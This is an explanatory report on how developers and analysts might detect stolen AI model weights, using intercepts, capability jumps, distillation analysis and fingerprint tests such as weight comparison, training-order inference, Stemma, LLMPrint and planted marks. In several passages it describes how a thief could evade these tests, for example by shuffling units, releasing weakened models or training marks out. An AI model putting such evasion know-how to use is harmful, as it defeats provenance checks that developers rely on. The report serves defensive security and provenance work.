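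The work was slow. According to NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), the codebreakers found a way into the KGB's cipher in 1944, but Meredith Gardner, the project's main translator, read the first parts of its telegrams only in the summer of 1946. That December he read a 1944 telegram that listed leading scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb. The Army told the FBI about the codebreaking in 1947.

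In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr (2017) name the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the technician David Greenglass as Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. The three passed on the process for extracting bomb-grade uranium, plans for production plants, and the principles of implosion, which made a plutonium bomb possible. Haynes and Klehr think the Soviet Union got a bomb several years sooner because of the thefts.

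These telegrams are better evidence than a boast in a chat. In April 1945 Moscow told its New York office that information from Fuchs was "of great value" and that a recent report contained its first details of a particular way to separate uranium. Moscow was writing to its own officers, in a cipher it trusted, about material it had received. A similar message about stolen weights might confirm that the file had arrived and report how the model performed in its first tests.

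Even so, the telegrams used cover names, so investigators could identify Fuchs only by working out who had been in the right place and had known the right things. They identified him in the summer of 1949, more than four years after that telegram and at about the time of the first Soviet atomic test. Some cover names remain unsolved, including PERS, which belonged to an important atomic spy. The analysts also made mistakes. A footnote to one translated telegram identified BUMBLE-BEE as Greenglass, but the name in that telegram meant the journalist Walter Lippmann, and someone had to correct the footnote by hand.

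Most of the traffic stayed unreadable. The codebreakers could read 49% of the telegrams that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, but only 1.8% of those from 1942. A suspect's absence from the readable 1942 telegrams is therefore very weak evidence of innocence. Even good evidence was hard to use. OSTI, the U.S. Energy Department's technical information office, notes that the government never prosecuted Hall because it had too little other evidence and would not reveal Venona in open court.

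A four-year delay would be much worse for AI weights, because the stolen model would be obsolete before anyone learned of the theft, though the finding might still expose an insider. Modern encryption, properly used, also gives codebreakers no opening like the reused pads, so an agency would probably need access to a phone or computer at one end of the conversation.

### Staged messages and the same source twice

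The KGB learned about the codebreaking early. It had an agent, Bill Weisband, inside the codebreakers' Russian section from 1945, and another, Kim Philby, later received summaries of the translations. The KGB could not take back telegrams the Americans already held. But a rival that knows an agency is reading a channel can put false messages on it, for the same reasons it might send a false volunteer. It could also send a slightly different story through each of several channels and learn which one the agency is reading from the version the developer reacts to.

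A single false message is easier to fake than the ordinary traffic that should surround a stolen model, which would include requests for storage, arguments over chips and complaints about bugs, from many people over several months. Analysts should therefore check for that traffic before relying on a single message, as they should have checked for the radio traffic that was missing on 4 August. Messages that the agency recorded before the rival could have known about the interception are also safer to rely on.

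People whose messages an agency intercepts usually don't know it is listening, so they have no reason to invent a story for it, as Curveball apparently did to get asylum. An engineer may still lie to impress a colleague, though. If the agency keeps the original message, analysts can reread the engineer's exact words, whereas they usually get a human source's account through a case officer. But they can't ask the engineer what "parameters" meant, as a case officer could with a source.

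An intercept adds little when it only records a human source repeating a claim. Suppose the engineer who told a case officer about stolen weights also texts a friend about them. The text makes it less likely that the engineer invented the story for the officer. But if the engineer misunderstood what was on the server, both accounts are wrong for the same reason. This kind of circular reporting is hard to spot because the intercept may identify the sender only by a phone number.

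## Sudden jumps in a rival model's ability

An analyst with no informants or intercepts can still notice that a rival's new model is much better than expected. Some people take this as a sign of theft because they doubt that the company could have improved so quickly by itself. American analysts drew a similar inference from Chinese nuclear tests in the 1990s. A jump is evidence about how the rival built the new model, so it bears more directly on whether that model was derived from stolen weights than on whether the rival has them.

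### Measuring a jump

A capability jump is the gap between how well a model performs and how well its maker's resources and record would lead one to expect:

jump = observed ability − predicted ability

The prediction should reflect the rival's computing power, staff, data and past pace. Analysts have to estimate all of these as well as the observed ability.

Analysts estimate a model's ability from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and the best score had risen to 158.6 by March 2026, a gain of about 1.2 points a month. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, a score of 144.6, with a margin of error from 141.0 to 147.2. That range is 6.2 points wide, which equals about five months of progress by the leading models.

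Past pace is the easiest part of the prediction. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, scored 139.3, and its May update scored 141.8. Extending that trend to December predicts a score of 145.3 for V3.2, which scored 0.7 points lower. But the errors in the three scores, if independent, combine to about 7 points either way. DeepSeek was improving by about 0.6 points a month, so V3.2 could have been a year ahead of schedule without the difference being clearly distinguishable from error.

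Analysts estimate the computing power used to train a model by multiplying the number of weights it uses on each token by the number of tokens it trained on, and then by six. This works well when the maker publishes both numbers. Epoch AI is "confident" that DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but it calls its figure for Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max "speculative" and gives no figure for many other models.

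Even an exact figure for computing power would not predict ability well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as xAI's Grok 3, released six months earlier, though Epoch AI's estimates imply that training it took about one-seventieth of the computing power. OpenAI didn't need anyone else's weights to do this, because by then it had better methods and larger models of its own to learn from.

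Data may matter more than model design, and companies rarely disclose their data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. Their largest runs used less than a 300,000th of V3's computing power, so the proportions may differ for large models. Nobody has a formula for predicting a benchmark score from the number of good engineers a company has.

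### The gap between American and Chinese models

The most recent official American measurement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5 and was about eight months behind the leading American models.

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take 28. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 has an even chance of solving.

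Epoch AI's figure is similar. It found that from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap may have narrowed since. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026, the best models with published weights, which are now Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months.

Some reports give a much smaller gap. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. These percentages depend heavily on the test, because any two good models will look equal on an easy enough one. In CAISI's results, V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but on a set of hacking challenges V4 scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

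### Benchmarks that the maker chose

Concluding from a sudden jump in ability that a rival holds stolen weights requires four premises. The jump must be real, analysts must know what resources the rival has, honest work with those resources must not be enough to explain the jump, and theft of the weights must be a more likely explanation than distillation or leaked methods.

A jump may appear only on the benchmarks that the rival chose to report. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. An analyst who relied on that report would have concluded that DeepSeek had moved roughly six months closer to the leaders, but CAISI's tests showed no such jump. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it included two whose questions were not public, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained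 on them.

Independent tests sometimes confirm a sudden jump. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) reported that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published. An independent index ranked K3 just below that model but well above earlier Chinese ones. So K3's improvement was real, even if Moonshot's own tests overstated it.

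### Resources that nobody can count

If analysts underestimate how many chips a rival has, a model it trained without stolen weights will look like a sudden jump in ability. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips missing from any count based on legal sales. Spending is also hard to measure. The Stanford report puts American private investment in AI at 23 times China's, but that comparison excludes Chinese state spending.

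The best-known mistake of this kind concerns DeepSeek's R1. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of the company before the release took $1 trillion off American technology stocks. The surprise was so large partly because observers knew so little beforehand.

Much of the shock came from a reported training cost of $5.6 million. That was DeepSeek's estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for the final training of V3, the model it turned into R1. The estimate left out earlier experiments, salaries and the extra training that produced R1. The Next Web reports that, according to the American agencies' advisory, it also left out the cost of data that DeepSeek had obtained through malicious distillation. Some people compared the $5.6 million with an American company's whole budget, which pays for a research program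 and not just one training run.

Patel and Han's two gains make R1 less surprising. R1 scored well above GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about a fifth of the computing power. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient over six years, or nearly twice as efficient each year. At that rate, two years of ordinary progress would account for most of the saving. R1 had also learned to reason at length before answering, which could explain much of its higher score.

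DeepSeek had not caught up either. By Epoch AI's measure, no Chinese model came within four months of the American leaders between 2023 and the end of 2025. An earlier CAISI evaluation found that DeepSeek's models performed worse and cost more than American ones.

Distillation may explain some of what remains. The advisory accuses DeepSeek of running organized distillation campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024. DeepSeek released V3 that December, so campaigns that began in the autumn would have come too late for most of V3's training, though they could have helped with R1. No agency has publicly accused DeepSeek of stealing weights. Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, any American developer that suspected copying could have compared them with its own.

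### Large jumps without theft

A company can speed up suddenly without stealing weights, as OpenAI's record shows. In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and largest stage of training. The text was OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

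On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI produced that curve after failing to scale up this stage of training for two years. In this account, OpenAI then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and already had plenty of chips available. Outsiders mostly see finished models, so a long delay followed by a fix can look to them like a sudden jump. If a Chinese company had produced the same curve, somebody would surely have suspected theft.

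The jump may also be partly an artifact of how it was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern about this but expresses doubt about it. OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text and changed how they tokenized text partway through the series, which can affect the scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, relays METR's observation that the break in trend does not appear in Epoch AI's index. An analyst who had only the perplexity scores or only the index could easily have misjudged OpenAI's progress.

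The loss figures miss other jumps entirely. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. That 22-point gap is about 18 months of progress at the leaders' recent pace, but OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

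The same advance can reach different companies at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, observes that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index suddenly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speedup came from the same large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which arrived there later. Someone who saw only the two curves might think the second company had taken something from the first.

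A new technique doesn't improve every score. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found none on one of its four measures, a set of unusual programming tasks that allow five attempts and no outside tools. So it isn't suspicious in itself if some of a rival's scores rise sharply while others barely move.

### Distillation and leaked methods

Even if a jump is real and the rival's own work can't explain it, the cause may be distillation or somebody else's methods rather than stolen weights. Toner told the Senate that Anthropic had detected three Chinese companies using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, which Anthropic judged to be distillation. Distilled data could help a rival a lot, since data was the larger source of progress in Patel and Han's experiments.

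Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and that the public evidence doesn't settle how much it helps. Leaked methods are at least as hard to rule out, because one borrowed idea can make the next model improve abruptly.

The level the rival's model reaches is more informative than the size of the jump. A company that copies a model gets all of that model's abilities at once, along with its odd weaknesses. If the new model performs like one American model on dozens of unrelated tests, and the rival released no intermediate models, copying becomes more plausible. Fingerprint tests look for this kind of resemblance in much finer detail.

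A sudden jump in ability might be only weak evidence that a model derives from stolen weights. In the earlier hypothetical example of 10 derived models, 30 distilled ones and 60 unrelated ones, suppose 5 of the derived models make a startling jump, along with 9 of the distilled ones and 6 of the unrelated ones. Only 5 of the 20 models that jumped derive from stolen weights, so a jump raises the probability from 10% to 25%.

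### Many releases and a few surprises

Those figures hold only if the analyst picked the model before looking at its score. In practice, people usually notice the score first. Gul counts dozens of strong AI companies in China, and each may release several models a year.

Suppose an analyst calculates, for each new model, a range that should contain 95% of honest results. About one honest model in 40 will land above its range by luck. Among 40 honest releases, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The press will write about that one and ignore the other 39. Checking each model on 35 benchmarks creates many more chances for a surprise.

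The analyst can guard against this by setting a stricter threshold in advance. If only one honest model in 1,000 would cross it by luck, the chance of a false alarm among 40 releases falls to about 4%. A stricter threshold doesn't help with honest breakthroughs, which will cross almost any threshold. A second test on fresh questions can expose a lucky score, but an honest breakthrough will show up again.

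### A thief who shows no jump

A careful thief can also avoid a sudden jump by releasing a weakened version of the stolen model, for instance by limiting how long it reasons before it answers, and then improving it a little every few months. A rival that stole every leading American model and released each one seven months later would match the average gap that Epoch AI measured.

The absence of a jump is therefore weak evidence of innocence. In the example, 80 of the 100 models made no jump and 5 of those derive from stolen weights, so seeing no jump lowers the probability of theft only from 10% to about 6%. Even this overstates what the analyst can learn, because the example covers only models that someone can test. If a rival keeps its stolen copy for its own hackers, the analyst has no test scores to compare.

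## How fingerprint tests compare two models

A developer can look for copying more directly by giving the same inputs to its own model and the rival's. If both show a pattern of responses that is rare in unrelated models, one may derive from the other. Such a pattern is called a behavioral fingerprint if it also persists in copies of a model.

The tests the developer can run depend on its access to the suspect model. Some companies, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights. Others sell access through an API. Some APIs return the model's text along with the probability the model gave each token, but many return only the text.

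Most tests produce a score and report a match if it passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of true derivatives that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of unrelated models that do. A developer can catch more copies by lowering the threshold, but it will then accuse more innocent companies. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

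### Comparing the weights directly

A model's weights start as random numbers, so two companies that train separately end up with very different weights, even if they use the same data. A modified copy usually stays close to the original.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test of whether two models are independent. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small calculating elements called hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model derives from the other, the first unit usually pairs with the first, the second with the second, and so on. If the models are independent, the pairs are in random order. The test then calculates a p-value, which is the probability that the two orders would agree at least this closely if the models were independent.

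The researchers tried the test on 21 models with the same design as Llama 2, whose weights Meta has released. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. One of the derivatives had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Meta used for Llama 2.

They also tested Miqu, a model that had actually leaked. An anonymous user posted it in January 2024 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. According to Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, the head of the AI company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model, which an employee of a business partner had made public. The test showed that Miqu derived from Llama 2, but it could not have shown who leaked the model.

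A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the model's hidden units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues devised a second test that first matches the two models' units by comparing how they respond to the same inputs. It doesn't give exact p-values, but on 141 pairs of independent models its results behaved much like p-values. For every related pair the result was almost zero, even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch. It can also locate the copied parts. For example, it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B became the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

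Both tests classify a distilled model as independent, because it started from its own random weights. Matching weights are therefore much stronger evidence of copying than matching answers, which distillation can also produce.

### The training-order test

If the rival keeps its weights secret but its API returns token probabilities, the developer can look in the rival's model for traces of its own training run. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a passage gives the passage's likelihood under that model. Training on a passage raises its likelihood, but the effect fades as the model trains on other passages, so passages from late in training leave slightly stronger traces than those from early on.

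Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, built a test on this fading. It has four steps:

1. The developer picks passages at random from its training records and notes when its model saw each one.
2. It obtains the suspect model's log-likelihood for each passage, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities.
3. It subtracts the log-likelihood that an unrelated reference model gives the same passage, because some passages are easy for any model to predict.
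4. It ranks the passages by the result and by training time, and measures how well the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of passages and d is the difference between a passage's two ranks. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

Suppose a developer trained its model on five passages in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the suspect's likelihoods rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the passages are one place out, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 give a ρ of 0.8 or more, so the p-value is 8/120, or about 7%.

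This p-value is exact because the developer shuffled its data before training, which made every order equally likely. If the suspect model has no connection to that training run, the likelihoods it assigns can't depend on which order the shuffle produced. This holds even if the rival trained on the same documents, because it would have seen them in a different order. Few other kinds of evidence about stolen weights have an error rate that can be calculated this precisely.

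Real correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of passages. Nobody could count the possible orders of a million passages, but a standard formula gives nearly the same answer:

t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

If ρ is 0.01, comparing the models on 100,000 passages gives a t of about 3.2. A t at least that large would occur by chance about once in 1,300 tests. With a million passages, t rises to 10 and the probability falls to about 1 in 10<sup>23</sup>.

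### Results on 41 derivatives

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training data and order are public. The derived models had 1 billion to 12 billion weights, and other people had made most of them using common kinds of further training. The paper's abstract reports p-values of at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases, though its tables show seven exceptions.

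Four of the seven still had p-values below 1 in 50,000. The test really failed only on the other three, all small models with 1.4 billion weights. These three had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. They typically gave the correct next token less than a quarter of the probability that the original models gave it. A thief could perhaps escape the test the same way, but would have a badly damaged model to sell.

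The traces also survive a lot of further training. One OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens since the pass through the data that the researchers were checking. The test still gave a p-value below 1 in 10,000, though it required 256 million tokens of test passages.

The test also exposed a labelling mistake. Pythia's makers trained some models on a large collection of text and others on the same collection with duplicates removed. The model pythia-2.8b-deduped was supposed to be in the second group, but its likelihoods showed no correlation with the order of the deduplicated data (p = 0.91) and were correlated with the order of the original data (p ≈ 10<sup>-60</sup>). Researchers had commonly used this model to study training, apparently without noticing the mistake. A developer with a similar mistake in its own records could test a true copy of its model and wrongly clear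 the rival.

According to the paper's appendix, the Pythia tests used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens each, or 6.4 million tokens, and the OLMo tests used 1 million to 5 million passages. (The main text gives lower totals.) The researchers estimate that 64 million tokens usually bring the p-value below 1 in 1,000, and that this would have cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap OpenAI model. Cost is therefore not much of an obstacle. But the estimate is based on sending tens of millions of short requests, all made from pieces of the developer's training data, and a rival that watches its traffic might well notice them.

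### When the suspect returns only text

If the developer can't see the suspect model's token probabilities, it can give the model the first 16 tokens of a training passage and check whether the next token the model generates matches the training records. A single try gives a very crude estimate of that token's probability, but with 3 million passages, one try each was enough to identify an unmodified OLMo model with a p-value of about 1 in 6,000. Four tries each lowered the p-value to about 1 in 2 million.

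The rival might block the developer's accounts, leaving the developer only text from the rival's model that other people have published. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways of testing such text. The first counts the phrases the text shares with different stages of the training data, and it needs at least several hundred thousand tokens of text. The second repeats the last part of the developer's training several times with the data in a new order, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained ones do. On an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, the second test gave a typical p-value of about 1 in 700 from 640 tokens of text, but the results varied widely. Repeating even 1% of a leading model's training would also be expensive.

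Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, measured how much a tester loses by seeing only a model's text. Their method, LLMPrint, uses about 300 prompts that ask for a random word. Each prompt ends in a string of odd tokens, chosen by a computer search so that the developer's model is slightly more likely to output one particular word than another. Because the difference is slight, an unrelated model should often favor the other word, while a derivative should mostly favor the same one.

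If the API returns probabilities, one query shows which word the suspect model is most likely to output. If it returns only text, the tester has to repeat each prompt about 100 times and count the answers. Checking a suspect took about 14 seconds with probabilities and 28 minutes without them. Accuracy changed less than speed. In tests on 693 variants of five models, the method identified between 88% and 97% of the true derivatives with probabilities and between 81% and 98% with text alone. The rate with probabilities depended on the original model and how people had modified it. The false positive rate never exceeded 1.5%.

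Counting how often two models agree on ordinary questions is a much simpler test, but it can mistake independent models for copies because models with similar training data agree anyway. Kuditipudi and colleagues checked an earlier method of this kind on two Pythia models that had trained separately on nearly the same text. The two agreed on 80% of the prompts, while one of them agreed with its own derivative on only 77%. Under that method, the probability of such close agreement between independent models would have been about 1 in 100,000, so the test would have wrongly reported a copy.

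### Stemma: looking for the same odd mistakes

Two students who both answer an exam question correctly have done nothing suspicious, but a teacher may wonder if they share the same strange mistakes. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, apply this idea to AI models. They start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark of exam questions. The developer's model answers each question four times, with the four options in a different arrangement each time, so that a habit of choosing "A" doesn't look like an opinion. A question stays in the pool if it passes three checks:

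- The model chooses the same wrong option in more than half of the arrangements.
- On average across the arrangements, it gives that option at least as much weight as the strongest alternative.
- An unrelated model chooses the same wrong option in fewer than half of the arrangements.

Stemma then ranks the remaining questions:

ranking score = r − 0.5 × b

Here r measures how strongly the developer's model prefers its wrong answer, and b measures how often the unrelated model makes the same mistake. Both are in standard deviations from the average, and r is limited to between -2 and 2. The 40 highest-ranked questions become the fingerprint.

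The developer tests a suspect model by asking it these 40 questions in all four arrangements. The suspect's score is the share of its 160 answers that repeat the recorded mistakes. An answer that does not clearly choose an option counts as a mismatch. Building the fingerprint took about four and a half minutes, and checking a suspect took 38 seconds.

Selecting the questions makes a large difference. In one example, the researchers compared a Qwen model from Alibaba with a derivative of it and with an unrelated Qwen model. Out of 40 random questions, the derivative usually gave the same answer as the original on 32, and the unrelated model did on 21. Out of 40 selected questions, the figures were 39 and 10.

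For the full test, Zhang and colleagues collected 56 public models in seven groups of eight related models, with no relation between groups. Three of the groups are Qwen models with similar designs, which makes them harder to tell apart. The researchers built fingerprints for 14 models and compared each with the other 55, which gave 770 pairs, 98 related and 672 unrelated. With the threshold set so that no more than 1% of the unrelated pairs matched, Stemma detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%).

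Random questions detected only 14% at the same false positive rate. Using only questions that the original model got wrong raised this to 44%, and adding the other checks raised it to 67%. The ranking produced the remaining gain. Stemma also detected 93.5% on a second set of 1,260 pairs, which included ways companies customize a model without changing its weights, such as giving it a persona or adding search results to the question.

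Zhang and colleagues warn against using a fingerprint score as the "sole basis for attribution or enforcement decisions", because a false match could cause a company legal or reputational harm. They recommend reading the score alongside development records, licenses and other technical evidence. They also assumed that the suspected company was not trying to evade the test, though a thief probably would try to.

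### Why published detection rates differ so much

On the same 770 pairs, four older methods detected only 7% to 19% of the related models. Much of the gap between them and Stemma comes from how the researchers formatted the questions. A chat model normally receives a question inside a template of extra instructions, while a model without chat training receives the bare text. Many comparisons mixed the two formats, which sharply lowered the older methods' detection rates. When Zhang and colleagues used bare text throughout, the method that had confused the two Pythia models rose from 19% to 82%, not far below Stemma's 90%.

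They also ran a reduced version of LLMPrint, with 100 prompts and a much shorter search for the odd tokens, because they estimated that the full version would take more than 240 days on one chip. The reduced version detected 7%, whereas Hu and colleagues reported at least 81% for the full one.

Results on another benchmark are much less encouraging. In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that swaps letters in a prompt and compares how the two models' answers change. They tested it on LeaFBench, which compares 13 original models with 149 suspects. It detected 40% of the derivatives at a 1% false positive rate, the best result of any text-only method in their comparison, which did not include Stemma. Even a method with access to the models' internal workings detected only 63%. A developer probably shouldn't assume that a published rate will hold for its own model,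 and should measure it again on known copies and on models known to be unrelated.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, criticize most fingerprint methods for setting thresholds by rules of thumb, without guaranteeing an error rate. Their alternative compares a suspect with many possible ancestors at once. It removes the closest one, then the next closest, and stops when the rest are about equally distant. The removed models form a list of likely ancestors. In trials with 50 candidates, including two true ancestors, the list contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 models on average. But their method's guarantee covers only the risk of missing a true ancestor. A model that is unusually similar for an innocent reason, like the second Pythia model, could still be listed.

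### Planted fingerprints

A developer can also prepare for a theft by training a fingerprint, a secret response pattern, into its model. The simplest kind is a handful of secret questions with secret answers. One method, Chain & Hash, uses ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers, and reports a match if the suspect model gets at least two right. A model that picked from the list at random would pass only about once in 1,500 tests, and an ordinary model would be unlikely to answer from the list at all.

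Xu and colleagues say a good fingerprint should be easy for the owner to verify, hard for anyone else to find, and absent from unrelated models. It should also survive changes to the model and leave the model's performance intact. Fingerprints that rely on secret questions often don't survive such changes. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a fingerprinted model ordinary further training on each of four datasets. They tested five older methods of planting fingerprints. Fingerprints from only one method survived training on all four datasets, and those from another survived none.

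Their own method, PROSE, hides the mark in how the model organizes its conclusions. The researchers trained models to end answers to math problems with a sentence that relates the calculation to the result in one of a few secret ways, whatever the words and numbers. A tester then asks the suspect 100 ordinary math questions and counts the answers that follow one of these patterns. The count has to exceed a threshold:

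threshold = M × p + √((M / 2) × ln(1 / α))

M is the number of questions. The researchers set p, a cautious estimate of how often an unmarked model uses one of the patterns by chance, at 2.95%. The tolerated false positive rate, α, is 1 in 1,000. The formula gives 21.5, which they rounded up to 22. Marked models normally followed a pattern in 96 to 100 of the 100 answers.

Sun and colleagues detected the mark in all 57 of their main tests, which included compressing the models and rewording the questions. None of the three unmarked models matched. Three models are far too few to establish a false positive rate, so the 1 in 1,000 figure depends on the calculation. It would be wrong if a rival's model happened to use the secret patterns more than 2.95% of the time.

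The PROSE mark also passes to distilled models. The researchers trained new models on 1,000 answers from a marked one. When just 50 of those answers were to math problems, the new model followed a secret pattern in 57 of 100 answers. None of the marks from the five older methods carried over. PROSE is therefore good at detecting copying but bad at showing whether it was theft or distillation. To distinguish the two, a developer might plant one mark that distillation passes on and another that it doesn't, although the second kind is often easier to erase.

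A developer has to plant a mark before the weights are stolen, since it can't alter a copy the thief already has. It also has to store the secret questions or patterns away from the weights, because a thief who takes both can train the mark out.

### What a match is worth

Stemma's published match rates are 87.8% for related pairs of models and at most about 1% for unrelated pairs. A match is therefore at least about 88 times as probable if the models are related, which is a likelihood ratio of 88 or more. A failure to match is weaker evidence that the models are unrelated. It occurs in 12.2% of related pairs and at least about 99% of unrelated ones, so it is about eight times as probable if the models are unrelated.

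The ratio of 88 is imprecise because the 1% false-match rate comes from only six or seven false matches in 672 pairs. The true rate could easily be 2%, which would cut the ratio to 44.

The ratio compares related models with unrelated ones, not stolen models with distilled ones. Some models in Stemma's collection have "distill" in their names, but they count as derivatives because their makers started from the weights of another model in the same group. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often a match occurs when a company has only distilled the original.

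The training-order test appears to give a far larger ratio. If a match means a p-value of at most 1 in 100 million, 34 of the 41 derivatives (83%) match. Dividing 83% by the probability of a chance match gives a ratio of 83 million. But when chance matches are this rare, the tester's mistakes matter much more than chance. If software bugs or mix-ups between models caused a false match in one test in 1,000, the ratio would be only about 830. The p-value doesn't rule out distillation either, because a distilled model has learned from the developer's model and so is not independent of that model's training run. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test whether traces of the training order pass to a distilled model.

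### Who can run each test

| Test | What the developer supplies | What the tester needs from the suspect | Published result | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights (Zhu and colleagues) | Its weights | Its weights | Found all 69 related pairs | 70 billion weights |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Training passages and their order | Token probabilities, or millions of text answers | p-value of at most 1 in 100 million for 34 of 41 derivatives | 12 billion |
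| LLMPrint (Hu and colleagues) | About 300 prompts made using its weights | Token probabilities, or about 30,000 text answers | Detected 81% to 98%, with at most 1.5% false positives | 20 billion |
| Stemma (Zhang and colleagues) | 40 questions chosen using its model's token probabilities | 160 text answers | Detected 87.8%, with 1% false positives | 14 billion |
| Planted patterns (Sun and colleagues) | A mark planted before the theft | 100 text answers | Detected 57 of 57 | 7 billion |

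An outsider can't run any of these tests on a closed model without the developer's help. The training-order test requires the most sensitive material, which a developer may withhold partly for fear of copyright claims. If the developer runs the test itself, everyone else has to trust a company with a strong interest in the result. As a compromise, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer reveal only part of the order, such as when it trained its model on each Wikipedia article, and that an independent party do the calculation.

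Stemma is easier to hand over to a government laboratory, because a developer could share the 40 questions and the expected mistakes without revealing its weights or data. The laboratory could then query the rival's product like any other customer. The developer and the laboratory would both need to keep the questions secret, since a rival that learned them could train its model to answer differently.

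All these results come from open models that are small by current standards. A four-terabyte weights file would hold more than 140 times as many weights as the largest model in Stemma's collection. The training-order test may work better at that size, because larger Pythia models kept stronger traces of their training order than smaller ones did. Stemma might need new questions, because it relies on models' mistakes and the best models make few on MMLU.

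## Why a fingerprint match may not mean stolen weights, and why a thief may show none

Distillation is the main reason to doubt that a fingerprint match means stolen weights. A company that distills another company's model is trying to make its own model resemble it, so some similarity is to be expected.

### What a distilled model picks up

During distillation, the new model (the student) learns to predict the answers of the original (the teacher), one token at a time. It learns whatever helps it do this, which includes the facts and reasoning the student's makers wanted but also the teacher's frequent phrases, the usual length and layout of its answers, and how it refuses requests. If some of the answers contain the teacher's name, the student may give that name as its own.

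A rival's model calling itself Claude is weak evidence of theft. The model may have learned the name from Claude's answers during distillation, or from the many chatbot conversations people post online. A thief would presumably train a stolen model to use a new name before selling it, so the wrong name may be slightly stronger evidence of distillation than of theft.

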